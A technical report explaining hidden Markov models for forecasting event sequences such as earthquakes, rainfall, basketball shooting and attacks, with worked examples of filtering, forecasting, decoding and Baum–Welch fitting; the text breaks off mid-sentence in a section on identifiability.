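# Hidden Markov models for forecasting event sequences in finance, earthquakes, rainfall and political conflict

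## What a hidden-state model of events is

A hidden Markov model (HMM) is a statistical model of a sequence in which the chance of each observation depends on a condition that nobody observes directly, called the hidden state. The hidden state can change at random from one step to the next. Statisticians apply HMMs to many kinds of data, including sound and share prices, but event forecasting usually uses a simpler sequence of zeros and ones, where a one means that it rained that day, a company defaulted that month, or an armed group attacked that week. The model also covers sequences with more than two possible entries, such as peace, threats and open fighting.

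The simplest summary of an event sequence is its base rate, the long-run share of steps on which the event occurs. If it rains on 30 days in every 100, a forecaster with no other information can give a 30% chance of rain every day and be right on average. Clustering makes a better forecast possible, since wet days tend to follow wet days and attacks tend to come in waves. An HMM represents a wave as a period spent in a state where events are more likely, and the process usually stays in that state for a while before leaving.

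### From independent trials to a hidden state

The simplest model of events treats every step as a toss of the same biased coin. Its only parameter is the base rate, and it produces runs only by chance. *Preliminaries*, the opening chapter of Zucchini and MacDonald's (2009) textbook on HMMs, gives a series that this model does not fit, the yearly number of earthquakes of magnitude 7 or more worldwide from 1900 to 2006. If large earthquakes occurred independently at a constant rate, the variance of the yearly counts would be about equal to their mean, but the mean is about 19 and the variance about 52.

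One repair is to assume two or more different rates, one of which is drawn at random each year. This "mixture" can reproduce the spread of the counts but not their order. Because each draw is independent of the earlier ones, busy years would be scattered at random, whereas in the real series they tend to sit next to one another. Replacing the independent draws with a Markov chain fixes this.

A Markov chain is a sequence of states in which the chance of the next state depends only on the present one. A table of these chances, the transition matrix, describes it completely once the starting point is fixed. Zucchini and MacDonald's example is a place with rather poor weather:

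| Today | Chance of rain tomorrow | Chance of sun tomorrow |
|---|---|---|
| Rainy | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Sunny | 0.6 | 0.4 |

If today is sunny, the chance of rain is 0.6 tomorrow and 0.78 the day after, and it rises towards 6/7 (about 0.86), the long-run share of rainy days. Knowing today's weather therefore helps less the further ahead we forecast, until the forecast is just the base rate. The same is true of knowing the current hidden state in an HMM.

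In the weather example the states are in plain view. An HMM puts the chain out of sight and adds a second layer, which Zucchini and MacDonald (2009), in *Hidden Markov models*, the chapter that follows, draw roughly like this:

```
hidden state      C1  →  C2  →  C3  →  C4
                  ↓      ↓      ↓      ↓
observation       X1     X2     X3     X4
```

Each hidden state has its own event probability: the chance of seeing a one while the process is in that state. With categories in place of zeros and ones, each state has a chance for every category. The arrows that are missing from the diagram matter as much as those that are there, since they stand for the model's two independence assumptions:

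- The next hidden state depends on the present hidden state and on nothing earlier.
- Each observation depends on the hidden state at that step and on nothing else, including earlier observations.

The second assumption is more debatable for real events. In an HMM, no observation directly affects the next, so one attack never provokes another. An attack is only evidence that the group is in an active state, and the active state makes further attacks likely. Where events do trigger each other, as with aftershocks or reprisals, the model can still reproduce the clustering, but it misrepresents the mechanism. The first assumption is also limiting, because it implies that the chance of leaving a state doesn't depend on how long the process has been in it. Unless the researcher adds more states, a war in its tenth year is as likely to end as a war in its first.

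### What the hidden layer adds

A simpler alternative is to skip the hidden layer and fit a Markov chain to the events themselves. The forecast then depends on whether an event happened at the last step. In this observed Markov model, the researcher reads the states directly from the data instead of inferring them.

A small made-up case shows where the two part company. Suppose that there is a quiet state with an event probability of 25% and an active state with one of 75%, and that the process stays where it is with probability 0.9 at each step. Spells then last ten steps on average and the base rate is 50%. The observed chain in the comparison has the same base rate and the same chance that one event directly follows another. These are the probabilities of an event at the next step:

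| Record so far | Independent trials | Markov chain on the events | HMM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | 50% | 60% | 60% |
| Two events | 50% | 60% | 65% |
| Three events | 50% | 60% | 67% |
| Three events, then none | 50% | 40% | 55% |

A short calculation called the forward recursion produces the last column. In the bottom row, a single blank step cancels the effect of the whole run before it on the observed chain's forecast, which drops below the base rate. The HMM's forecast stays above the base rate because it also uses the three events before the blank as evidence.

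An HMM can represent clustering that is weak from one step to the next but lasts a long time, which a simple chain on the events cannot. In a two-state chain on the events, the correlation between observations *k* steps apart is *r*<sup>*k*</sup>, where *r* is the correlation between neighbours. In a two-state HMM it is *A* × *w*<sup>*k*</sup>, where *w* is 1 minus the sum of the two probabilities of switching state, and *A* is a number no greater than 1 that grows as the event probabilities of the two states move apart. In the made-up case, *A* = 0.25 and *w* = 0.8, so the correlations over one, two and three steps are 0.2, 0.16 and 0.128, compared with 0.2, 0.04 and 0.008 for the observed chain.

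The gain may still be small. Zucchini and MacDonald use an exact example to prove that the observations of an HMM need not form a Markov chain. In their example, the chance of an event is 17/20 after one event and 29/34 after two. Any difference is enough for the proof, but this one is only 0.3 of a percentage point, too small for a forecaster to notice.

Nor is a hidden state the only way to get a longer memory. Zucchini and MacDonald (2009), in *Eruptions of the Old Faithful geyser*, fitted several models to one binary series, 299 successive eruptions from August 1985, each either short or long. They compared the models by AIC, a score that rewards fit and charges for every extra parameter, so that lower is better:

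| Model | Parameters | AIC |
|---|---|---|
| Independent trials | 1 | 389.6 |
| Markov chain on the last eruption | 2 | 272.5 |
| Markov chain on the last two eruptions | 4 | 262.2 |
| Two-state HMM | 4 | 262.6 |

Most of the improvement comes from including any memory of past eruptions. The HMM clearly beats the simple chain and ties with a chain that uses the previous two eruptions. The HMM and this longer chain also give similar forecasts. The last eruption on record was short, and the probability that the next three are long, short, long is 64% in the HMM and 66% in the longer chain. Most event series cluster, but the geyser's eruptions alternate, and a short one never follows another short one. AIC also measures fit to the same data the researchers used to fit the models, which is an easier test than new data.

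### The hot hand

The "hot hand" in basketball, a spell of unusually good shooting by a player or team, is a familiar example of a hidden state. Observers see only the hits and misses, and a lucky streak in a cold spell looks just like a hot spell. Ötting and Groll (2019), in *A regularized hidden Markov model for analyzing the "hot shoe" in football*, follow an earlier paper by Stone in pointing out that outcomes are only noisy measures of a player's underlying form. This is the argument for modelling the state rather than simply correlating each shot with the one before.

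Calvo, Armero and Spezia (2023), in *A Bayesian hidden Markov model for assessing the hot hand phenomenon*, applied the idea to all 11,042 shots the Miami Heat took in 105 games in the 2005–06 season. In their model, the team is either hot or cold at each shot. The chance of scoring depends on that state, the distance to the basket and whether the shot is a free throw, and it can also vary somewhat between games. A Bayesian fit gives a range of plausible values for each unknown quantity, with probabilities attached.

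Right at the basket, the team scores about 46% of the time in the model's cold state and almost always in its hot state. But the states hardly persist. The probability of switching from cold to hot between one shot and the next is 0.38, and from hot to cold 0.59, so the next shot is hot with probability 0.41 if the present one is hot and 0.38 if it is cold. Knowing the current state would therefore improve a forecast of the next shot by at most three percentage points. Calvo and colleagues report that cold streaks of more than three shots are much more common than hot ones (a probability of about 0.25 against less than 0.1) and speak of a "cold hand". But states drawn independently for each shot, 61% of them cold, would give about 0.23 and 0.06. The model separates two kinds of shot, but its transition matrix shows very little tendency towards streaks.

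The two states in the model's output are not evidence that the team had two moods. The model would have returned a "hot" state in any case, because the researchers fixed the number of states at two and required the hot one to have the higher chance of scoring. That requirement is a normal precaution to keep the labels from swapping during fitting.

*Longitudinal Bayesian networks for assessing team performance in the National Basketball Association* (Calvo, Palmí-Perales and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by a partly different team, assigns a hidden state to each game rather than each shot. It models 13 Philadelphia 76ers players over the 82 games of the same season, covering who played, for how many minutes, how many fouls they drew, and how many shots they took and made. In one version, the whole team is hot or cold for a game, and everyone's shooting rises or falls accordingly. A second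 version has no memory, and a third links each player's minutes to his minutes in the previous game. The versions were compared by WAIC, which uses the existing data to estimate how badly a model would predict new data, so lower scores are better. The hot-and-cold version and the version without memory scored almost identically, at 21,274.60 and 21,274.69. The version with linked minutes did best, at 21,194.13. This result favours including players' recent minutes, but leaves open whether some other kind of memory would have helped with the shooting itself.

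### Where the method came from

Leonard Baum and colleagues at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre in Princeton that worked for the American government, published the theory in a series of papers from 1966 onwards. Jack Ferguson, a mathematician who joined the institute in 1962, describes the theory's origins in *A conversation with John (jack) Ferguson about Lloyd Welch* (2023). He recalls that the Russian engineer Stratonovich had already worked out how to infer the hidden states when all the probabilities are known. In 1963 Lloyd Welch found a way to estimate the probabilities from the data, but he had only a heuristic argument for why it should work. Baum wanted a proof that each round of the procedure improves the fit, and he and others at the institute eventually supplied one. Baum called the model a "probabilistic function of a finite state Markov process". Ferguson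 credits a colleague, Lee Neuwirth, with the name "hidden Markov model".

Speech recognition made the method famous. According to *First-Hand:The Hidden Markov Model*, a memoir by the Bell Labs researcher Rabiner, Jim Baker read Baum's papers at Carnegie Mellon University, applied them to speech and took the approach to IBM in the 1970s. A set of lectures at the Princeton institute in 1980 got Bell Labs involved, and by the early 1990s HMMs were the preferred technology for recognising speech.

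Statisticians who worked with counts and categories came to hidden Markov models (HMMs) separately. In 1997, Iain MacDonald and Walter Zucchini published a book on hidden Markov "and other" models for discrete-valued series, meaning series of counts, categories or zeros and ones. They dropped the other models from *Hidden Markov Models for Time Series* (2009), explaining that most had led to few published applications. This is fair evidence that HMMs are convenient, but not that they forecast well.

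### Describing, labelling and forecasting

Researchers ask three different things of a fitted HMM, and success at one does not carry over to the others.

The first is a description of the past, covering how many states the series seems to need, how long they last, and how common events are in each. The Miami Heat model is used only for this. It estimates the share of shots that the team took in the cold state and does not predict future shots.

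Labelling means saying which state the process was in at each step. In speech recognition this is the whole purpose, since the hidden sequence represents the speaker's words, and anyone who knows those words can check the labels. Labels for rainfall or armed attacks usually can't be checked this way. Nobody will ever find out, for example, whether a militia was really in its active state in a given March. The labels also tend to look better than they are, because the analyst normally infers them from the complete record, including later events. An analyst who already knows about the attacks of April and May can much more easily say that an active spell began in March.

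A forecaster has only the record up to today. They use it to infer how likely each state is now, then project forward to the probability of an event tomorrow or next month. Forecasting is the one use in which the model can be shown to be wrong, because the forecast can be compared with what then happens. This report applies that test in each field. To pass, an HMM has to forecast events that were not used to fit it, and do so better than a simple method, such as predicting the base rate or repeating the last observation.

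## How the model turns past events into a forecast

The first step in an HMM forecast, called filtering, is to infer the present state from past events. The second is to project that state forward. With two states, both calculations are easy enough to do by hand.

### The model in symbols

Number the hidden states from 1 to *m*. Write *C<sub>t</sub>* for the hidden state at step *t*, and *X<sub>t</sub>* for the observation, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Three sets of numbers define the model:

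- δ<sub>*i*</sub> is the probability that the process starts in state *i*.
- γ<sub>*ij*</sub> is the probability of moving from state *i* to state *j* in one step. Together these make up the transition matrix, Γ.
- π<sub>*i*</sub> is the event probability of state *i*, so the chance of no event in that state is 1 − π<sub>*i*</sub>.

Zucchini and MacDonald call an HMM with binary observations a Bernoulli-HMM, while *Dual Filter* (2025), a paper on a new way of computing predictions from HMMs, calls it binary-valued. If each observation falls into one of *q* categories, each state needs *q* probabilities that add up to 1. Modellers often set the starting probabilities to the long-run shares of the states. Leaving those aside, a model with *m* states has *m*(*m* − 1) transition probabilities and *m*(*q* − 1) category probabilities to estimate. That is 4 numbers for two states and binary data,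 but 28 for four states and five categories, which is a lot to estimate from a short record.

The example in the rest of this section has two states, quiet and active. The steps could be weeks, and the events could be attacks.

| Present state | Event probability | Quiet at next step | Active at next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Active | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

In the long run, the process enters the active state as often as it leaves it. This happens when it is active on 20% of steps, because 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.2 × 0.2. The base rate is then 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.14.

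### Filtering

Suppose the record begins with an event, and before it the forecaster knew only the long-run shares. Either the process was active and produced an event, with probability 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10, or it was quiet and produced one anyway, with probability 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04. The probability that the process was active, given the event, is therefore 0.10/0.14, or 0.714.

The state may change before the next observation, so the probability of being active at the second step is 0.714 × 0.8 + 0.286 × 0.05 = 0.586. The forecaster then repeats the calculation with that observation, using 0.586 in place of the initial 0.2.

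In general, let α<sub>*t*</sub>(*j*) be the probability of seeing the observations up to step *t* and also being in state *j* at that step. The forward recursion is

α<sub>*t*</sub>(*j*) = [ Σ<sub>*i*</sub> α<sub>*t*−1</sub>(*i*) γ<sub>*ij*</sub> ] × *p<sub>j</sub>*(*x<sub>t</sub>*)

where *p<sub>j</sub>*(*x<sub>t</sub>*) is π<sub>*j*</sub> if there was an event at step *t* and 1 − π<sub>*j*</sub> if there was none. It starts from α<sub>1</sub>(*j*) = δ<sub>*j*</sub> *p<sub>j</sub>*(*x*<sub>1</sub>). The sum runs over every state the process could have come from. Both independence assumptions do some work here. The first allows a single number, γ<sub>*ij*</sub>, to cover the move from *i* to *j* whatever happened earlier, and the second does the same for the observation. Dividing each α<sub>*t*</sub>(*j*) by their total gives the filtered probabilities.

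*Modeling dependency between operational risk losses and macroeconomic variables* (2026), an application in finance, calls this set of probabilities the filtered belief state. A forecaster needs to keep only these probabilities, so two quite different histories lead to the same forecast if they end in the same filtered probabilities.

The recursion also makes the model practical. Over 100 steps, two states can form more than 10<sup>30</sup> different sequences, too many to add up their probabilities one by one. The recursion needs a number of operations proportional to *Tm*<sup>2</sup>, where *T* is the length of the record, so about 400 here. This efficiency was not common knowledge even in the 1990s. In a 1991 paper, Albert called the calculation infeasible for records of even moderate length, which MacDonald (1992) disputes in *Time Series Models for Discrete Data*. MacDonald's thesis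 fits HMMs to a sequence of more than 35,000 observations of wind direction.

The raw α values soon become too small for a computer to tell from zero. *How to build your latent Markov model* (Mews, Koslik and Langrock, 2024) gives the usual remedy, which is to divide the values by their total at each step, so that they add up to 1, and store the logarithm of that total. Each total is the model's probability for an observation just before it arrived (0.14 for the first event above). The product of the totals is the likelihood, which Baum–Welch and other fitting methods try to maximize.

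If an observation is missing at random, say because a rain gauge broke, the forecaster skips the multiplication by *p<sub>j</sub>* for that step and applies only the transition matrix. Doing the same would bias the estimate of the state if the gap is itself informative, as when reporters leave a town because the fighting has become too dangerous.

### One step ahead

After one event, the process is active at the next step with probability 0.586. The forecast is the average of the two event probabilities, weighted by the chance of each state: 0.586 × 0.5 + 0.414 × 0.05 = 0.314. Statisticians call this a mixture. The table compares the HMM with an observed Markov model, matched to it as in the previous section.

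| Record so far | Probability active now | Probability active next | HMM forecast of an event | Markov chain on the events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event | 0.714 | 0.586 | 0.314 | 0.314 |
| No event | 0.116 | 0.137 | 0.112 | 0.112 |
| Two events | 0.934 | 0.750 | 0.388 | 0.314 |
| Event, then none | 0.427 | 0.370 | 0.216 | 0.112 |

As in the earlier made-up case, the two models part company at the second observation.

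The forecasts have a narrow range. If the forecaster knew for certain that the process was active now, the chance of an event at the next step would be only 0.41, and if they knew it was quiet, the chance would be 0.0725. From the record alone, the forecast rises towards 0.401 as a run of events gets longer and falls towards 0.088 as a run of blanks gets longer. Since the model never makes an event more likely than not, yes-or-no predictions with a cut-off of 0.5 would be "no" at every step. They would discard the differences between the forecasts, even though a probability of 0.388 is almost three times the base rate.

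### Several steps ahead

For a forecast *h* steps ahead, the forecaster applies the transition matrix *h* times and then takes the same weighted average. Zucchini and MacDonald (2009), in *Forecasting, decoding and state prediction*, write this as

Pr(*X*<sub>*T*+*h*</sub> = *x*, given the record) = Σ<sub>*i*</sub> ξ<sub>*i*</sub>(*h*) *p<sub>i</sub>*(*x*)

where ξ<sub>*i*</sub>(*h*) is the probability of being in state *i* after *h* more steps. The event probabilities stay the same at every horizon, and only the weights change.

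In the example, if the probability of being active is *a* now, it is 0.8*a* + 0.05(1 − *a*) = 0.05 + 0.75*a* at the next step. Subtracting the long-run share from both sides shows that the distance from 0.2 shrinks to 0.75 of its size at each step. After *h* steps the probability of being active is 0.2 + (*a* − 0.2) × 0.75<sup>*h*</sup>, and the event forecast approaches 0.14 at the same speed:

| Steps ahead | HMM, after one event | HMM, after an event then none | Markov chain on the events, after one event |
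|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.314 | 0.216 | 0.314 |
| 2 | 0.270 | 0.197 | 0.175 |
| 5 | 0.195 | 0.164 | 0.140 |
| 10 | 0.153 | 0.146 | 0.140 |

The factor 0.75 is the second eigenvalue of the transition matrix. An eigenvalue is a factor by which a matrix stretches or shrinks certain combinations of its inputs. Every transition matrix has one equal to 1, which corresponds to the long-run shares. With two states, the second eigenvalue is the quantity *w* from the previous section, here 1 − 0.05 − 0.2. It measures how slowly knowledge of the current state loses its effect on the forecast. At 0.75, that effect halves about every two and a half steps. With more states there are several such factors, and the largest one other than 1 determines how quickly the effect fades in the long run.

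The earthquake counts from the previous section show how slowly a forecast can return to the long-run distribution. Zucchini and MacDonald fitted a three-state model to the yearly numbers of large earthquakes up to 2006, when the process was very probably in its least active state. Their forecast for 2007 has a mean of 13.7 earthquakes and a 90% interval from 8 to 21. For 2036, the mean is 18.0 and the interval runs from 9 to 32. Between those years, the probability of the least active state falls from 0.951 to 0.482, and its long-run share is 0.444. These figures imply that the gap between the probability and the long-run share shrinks by only about 8% a year. A forecast thirty years ahead also depends on the transition matrix staying the same, and the interval does not account for possible changes in it.

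The second eigenvalue governs how long the present state matters for the future, which is separate from how long old observations matter for the estimate of the present state. Suppose two forecasters use the example model, but one starts with a probability of 0.2 that the process is active and the other with 0.8. Their first forecasts are 0.14 and 0.41, but after both have seen one event and four blanks, their forecasts are 0.101 and 0.113. *Estimate exponential memory decay in Hidden Markov Model and its applications* (2017) ties the speed of this convergence to the Lyapunov exponents of the recursion, which are the average growth rates of a long product of random matrices. The matrices are random because they depend on the observations, so the speed depends on the event probabilities as well as on the transitions.

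### Categories, counts and waiting times

The recursion works for any kind of observation, as long as it has a probability in each state. Suppose that the weeks without an attack in the example are divided into peaceful weeks and weeks with threats. In the quiet state the probabilities of peace, threats and an attack are 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, and in the active state they are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. A week of threats raises the probability of being active from 0.2 to 0.333, and the forecast probability of an attack in the following week is 0.185. After a peaceful week it is 0.092. The binary version doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of week and gives 0.112 after either, so recording the threats adds information, provided that the analyst has estimated the extra probabilities well.

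For counts, each state has its own distribution over 0, 1, 2 and so on. The standard choice when the count has no upper limit, as with earthquakes, is a Poisson distribution, which describes independent events at a constant rate. When there is a limit, such as the number of companies that could default, the binomial distribution is used instead. Zucchini and MacDonald (2009), in *Extensions of the basic hidden Markov model*, point out that to forecast a binomial count, the forecaster has to know the number of trials at the future step or fit a second model to predict it. Otherwise they can forecast only the proportion of trials in which the event occurs.

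Another option is to model the waiting times between events. The simplest way is to treat each wait as one observation and let the state change only when an event occurs. Each step is then one event rather than a fixed length of time, so a forecast five steps ahead is for the wait between the fourth and fifth events from now. Some of the earthquake models covered later in the report forecast waiting times.

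Mews and colleagues describe a continuous-time alternative, the Markov-modulated Poisson process, in which the state sets the rate of events and can change at any moment. For a wait of length *y*, the recursion uses the matrix exp((*Q* − Λ)*y*)Λ in place of Γ. *Q* contains the rates of switching between states, and Λ contains the event rate of each state. The exponential accounts for any switching during the wait, when no events occur, and the final Λ accounts for the event that ends it. A long wait is evidence for a state with a low event rate.

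Working in continuous time also avoids having to choose a step length. Mews and colleagues warn that fitting irregular data to a regular grid is partly arbitrary and makes the results depend on the grid chosen. In the example, a second eigenvalue of 0.75 a week is equivalent to 0.32 over four weeks, so an analyst who counted attacks by the month would see much less persistence from one step to the next in the same conflict.

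### Several series and outside information

Several series can share one hidden state. Zucchini and MacDonald describe a rainfall model by Zucchini and Guttorp in which a common weather state determines the chance of rain at each of five sites. Given that state, rain at one site is independent of rain at the others, so the probability of a day's pattern of wet and dry sites is the product of the five sites' probabilities. The sites still tend to be wet together because they share the same weather state.

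Sharing a state gives the forecaster more evidence at each step. In a simple case, two towns are always in the same state and both have the event probabilities from the example. If there is an attack in the first town and none in the second, the forecast for either town next week is 0.264. If there are attacks in both, it is 0.397. With data from the first town only, the forecast would be 0.314 whether or not the second town was attacked. However, this approach assumes that the towns do share a state. If they have separate conflicts, a quiet week in one will wrongly lower the forecast for the other.

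Outside variables, which statisticians call covariates, can also enter the model. One way is to let them change the event probabilities within each state. The other is to let them change the transition matrix, so that the season or the state of the economy affects how easily the process becomes active. A probability has to stay between 0 and 1, so the usual formula works with the logarithm of the odds:

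log( γ<sub>12</sub> / (1 − γ<sub>12</sub>) ) = β<sub>0</sub> + β<sub>1</sub> *y<sub>t</sub>*

Here *y<sub>t</sub>* is the covariate, and the βs are numbers to estimate. For example, *y<sub>t</sub>* could be an index of tension that is normally 0. If β<sub>1</sub> = 1 and the probability of moving from quiet to active is 0.05 when the index is 0, that probability rises to 0.125 when the index is 1 and 0.28 when it is 2. Unlike in the basic model, the forecast probability of an attack can therefore rise before the first attack occurs.

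Forecasting with covariates, unlike describing the past, requires their future values. In this formula, *y<sub>t</sub>* belongs to the step the process is moving into, so even a forecast for tomorrow needs tomorrow's value. The time of year is known in advance, but for an interest rate or an index of tension, the forecaster has to predict the covariate as well, or build the model on past values from the start. A test that uses the true later values overstates how well the model forecasts. When covariates change with time, long-range forecasts also no longer return to a fixed base rate, as they do in the basic model. With a seasonal covariate, for example, they follow the seasons.

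### Spells of realistic length

In a basic HMM, the chance of leaving a state is the same at every step, so the length of a spell follows a geometric distribution. Active spells in the example last five steps on average, but the most common length is one step, at 20% of spells. About a third last longer than five steps. The large share of one-step spells is unrealistic for wars or recessions, which seldom end the week after they begin.

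A hidden semi-Markov model lets the analyst choose the distribution of spell lengths, so the chance of leaving a state can depend on how long the process has been there. *Hidden semi-Markov models with inhomogeneous state dwell-time distributions* (2024) handles this without new mathematics, using a method that Langrock and Zucchini published in 2011. The method splits each state into a chain of substates that have identical event probabilities and serve only to track how long the spell has lasted.

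For instance, a modeller can replace the active state with three substates. The process spends one step in the first and one in the second, then leaves the third with probability 1/3 at each step. Active spells now last at least three steps but still average five. If the forecaster knew that a spell had just begun, the chance of an event at the next step would be 0.5. If they knew that it had reached its third step or later, the chance would be 0.35. The basic model gives 0.41 in both cases.

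*Hidden Semi-Markov Models for Fully Functional Time Series* (2026) notes that this representation is exact if spells have a maximum length or a geometric tail, and that in other cases adding substates makes it as accurate as desired. The enlarged model is still an HMM, so filtering and forecasting work as before. The distribution of spell lengths is hard to estimate when data are scarce. A country with two civil wars on record provides at most two active spells, which is too few to learn the distribution's shape.

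### Smoothing and decoding

Filtering estimates the state probabilities at each step from the record up to that step, and smoothing revises them using later observations. Smoothing needs a second recursion, which runs backwards from the end of the record and computes β<sub>*t*</sub>(*i*), the probability of all the later observations if the process was in state *i* at step *t*. The smoothed probability of state *i* is proportional to α<sub>*t*</sub>(*i*) × β<sub>*t*</sub>(*i*). According to the tutorial *Hidden Markov Models* (Betancourt, 2025), the backward pass only doubles the amount of computation.

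The revisions can be large. After an event and a blank, the filtered probability that the process is active at the second step is 0.427. The smoothed probability for that step rises to 0.808 if the third step has an event and falls to 0.321 if it is blank. If an event follows, a chart of smoothed probabilities would show the process as probably active at step two, although a forecaster at the time could have done little better than guess. At the last step of the record, smoothing and filtering give the same probability because there are no later observations.

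Decoding replaces the probabilities with labels. Local decoding picks the most likely state at each step separately. Global decoding looks for the single most likely sequence of states as a whole, usually with the Viterbi algorithm. This is the forward recursion with the sum replaced by a maximum: for each state at each step, it keeps only the most probable route into that state, and at the end it traces the best route back to the start. After an event and a blank, there are four possible sequences:

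| States at steps one and two | Probability, given the record |
|---|---|
| Active, active | 0.416 |
| Quiet, quiet | 0.376 |
| Active, quiet | 0.198 |
| Quiet, active | 0.010 |

The Viterbi algorithm returns "active, active", even though the process is more likely than not to be quiet at step two. Local decoding gives "active, quiet", which has a probability of only 0.198 as a sequence. Both results are correct, because the Viterbi algorithm finds the most probable sequence as a whole, while local decoding finds the most probable state at each step. On the earthquake counts, Zucchini and MacDonald found that the two methods disagreed in three of the 107 years.

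They also measured how often the Viterbi labels are right by simulating 100,000 steps from their earthquake model, so that they knew the true states. The algorithm recovered about 93% of the states overall, and 87% for the most active state, which is also the rarest. This is a best case, because decoding used the exact model that had produced the data.

Even a good state label makes a poor forecast if it is treated as certain, because that ignores the chance that the process is in the other state. In the example, the Viterbi label is active, which gives an event probability of 0.41, while the local label is quiet, which gives 0.0725. The correct forecast, 0.216, averages the two values, weighted by the probability of each state.

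Labels for past steps can also change as new data arrive. If the third step is blank too, the most likely sequence becomes "quiet, quiet, quiet", which changes the first step's label from active to quiet. Smoothed probabilities shift too. A fair test of forecasts therefore has to rerun the filter at each step with only the data available at that time.

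## Fitting the model and testing its forecasts

The forecasts in the previous section used transition and event probabilities chosen for the example. A real forecaster has to estimate these probabilities from the record of past events. Most use maximum likelihood, which means choosing the values that make the observed record most probable under the model.

### Baum–Welch

If the states were visible, estimation would only require counting. The estimated chance of moving from quiet to active would be the number of such moves divided by the number of quiet steps. The event probability of the active state would be the share of active steps with an event.

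The Baum–Welch algorithm does the same with expected counts. It starts from a guess at the parameters, calculates how probable each state was at each step, and uses those probabilities to count fractions of visits instead of whole ones. It then computes new parameters from the fractional counts and repeats the process. Baum–Welch is a special case of expectation–maximization (EM). Dupont, Marcoux and colleagues (2024) write in *Improved order selection method for hidden Markov models* that the purpose of the expectation step is to allow maximization as if the states were known.

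Each round begins with the forward and backward recursions, which supply α and β. Summing α over the states at the last step gives *L*, the likelihood of the record. The algorithm then computes two sets of expected counts:

- The expected visit to state *i* at step *t* is *u<sub>t</sub>*(*i*) = α<sub>*t*</sub>(*i*) β<sub>*t*</sub>(*i*) / *L*. This is the smoothed probability of the state.
- The expected move from *i* to *j* between steps *t* − 1 and *t* is *v<sub>t</sub>*(*i*, *j*) = α<sub>*t*−1</sub>(*i*) γ<sub>*ij*</sub> *p<sub>j</sub>*(*x<sub>t</sub>*) β<sub>*t*</sub>(*j*) / *L*.

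These counts give the new parameter values. The new γ<sub>*ij*</sub> is the expected number of moves from *i* to *j*, divided by the expected number of visits to *i* before the last step. The new π<sub>*i*</sub> is the expected number of visits to *i* that coincide with an event, divided by the expected total number of visits to *i*. The new δ<sub>*i*</sub> is *u*<sub>1</sub>(*i*).

Here is one round on a record of eight steps, starting from the parameters of the quiet/active example:

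| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event | no | no | yes | yes | no | yes | no | no |
| Probability active | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.47 | 0.33 |

The bottom row adds up to 5.16 expected visits to the active state, and the three steps with events account for 2.65 of them. The new event probability of the active state is therefore 2.65/5.16, or 0.51. The other updates work the same way:

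| Parameter | Starting guess | After one round |
|---|---|---|
| Event probability, quiet | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| Event probability, active | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Quiet to active | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Active to quiet | 0.20 | 0.14 |

The first round raises the likelihood of the record from 0.0015 to 0.0049. No round can lower it, which is the property Baum wanted to prove, and the analyst stops when the changes become negligible. A single biased coin with a 3/8 chance of an event gives this record a probability of 0.0050, so after one round the two-state model still fits slightly worse than a model with no states.

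Under these formulas, a transition probability that starts at zero stays at zero, which is useful for building chains of substates. If both states start with the same event probability, and the starting probabilities δ equal the long-run shares, the algorithm can never separate the states. Because a single record has only one first step, the maximum-likelihood estimate of δ puts all the probability on one state. Setting δ to the long-run shares avoids this, but then the transition matrix no longer has a simple update and has to be estimated by numerical maximization.

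### Direct maximization and Bayesian sampling

The forward recursion also yields the likelihood as a product of matrices:

*L* = δ *P*(*x*<sub>1</sub>) Γ *P*(*x*<sub>2</sub>) Γ … Γ *P*(*x<sub>T</sub>*) **1**

where *P*(*x*) has the probabilities of observation *x* in each state on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and **1** is a column of ones. A general-purpose optimizer can search for the parameters that maximize *L* directly. Analysts usually let it work with log-odds, which can take any value, so that it never proposes a probability below 0 or above 1. Adding covariates is simpler this way, because the analyst changes the formula for Γ and leaves the optimizer alone. If several independent series share the same parameters, their likelihoods multiply.

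An analyst can keep all quantities as logarithms and add probabilities with the log-sum-exp function, instead of rescaling α at every step. Betancourt notes that working with logarithms is stable but slow, and that the built-in HMM functions in Stan, a program for Bayesian statistics, rescale instead.

Bayesian fitting starts with a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each set of parameter values is before seeing the data. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood and normalizing gives the posterior distribution, from which a sampling program draws thousands of parameter sets. Stan's sampler can't handle discrete unknowns such as the states, so the forward recursion first sums over them. The forecaster then computes a forecast from each draw and averages the results. Maximum likelihood forecasts usually use one set of estimates as if they were exact. The difference matters most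 for short records, where many parameter sets fit about equally well, but the prior also affects the forecast more when the record is short.

### Local maxima and swapped labels

An HMM's likelihood can have several peaks, and both Baum–Welch and standard optimizers climb whichever one is nearest to the starting guess. The usual remedy is to run the fit from many starting points and keep the one with the highest likelihood, which makes a poor fit less likely but can't rule one out. In *Selecting the Number of States in Hidden Markov Models*, Pohle, Langrock and colleagues (2017) used 150 random starting points for every model they fitted. In *Model Order Selection for Overparameterized Hidden Markov Models*, Khalil and Leung (2026) used 75. In *Earthquake Forecasting Using Hidden Markov Models*, Chambers, Baglivo and colleagues (2014) tried a grid of starting values and ran only the best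 one to convergence.

Some peaks differ only in how the states are numbered, which doesn't affect forecasts. A two-state model gives every possible record the same probability whether the quiet state is called 1 or 2, so each peak has a matching one with the labels swapped. With *m* states there are *m*! equivalent labellings. If a Bayesian sampler moves between labellings, the average "event probability of state 1" mixes different states and is meaningless. The labels can also switch between fits when an analyst refits the model every month and plots its parameters. Requiring π<sub>1</sub> < π<sub>2</sub> solves both problems in the two-state model, and Betancourt's Stan code imposes a similar ordering on the states' means.

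### What a binary record can identify

A more serious problem is that a stationary two-state model for binary data has four parameters, but the most obvious features of a record determine only three quantities. This problem remains even when the computer finds the maximum of the likelihood.

Let δ<sub>1</sub> and δ<sub>2</sub> be the long-run shares of the states. The mean of the series is δ<sub>1</sub>π<sub>1</sub> + δ<sub>2</sub>π<sub>2</sub>. The autocovariance at lag *h* measures how far observations *h* steps apart tend to be above or below the mean together. It is

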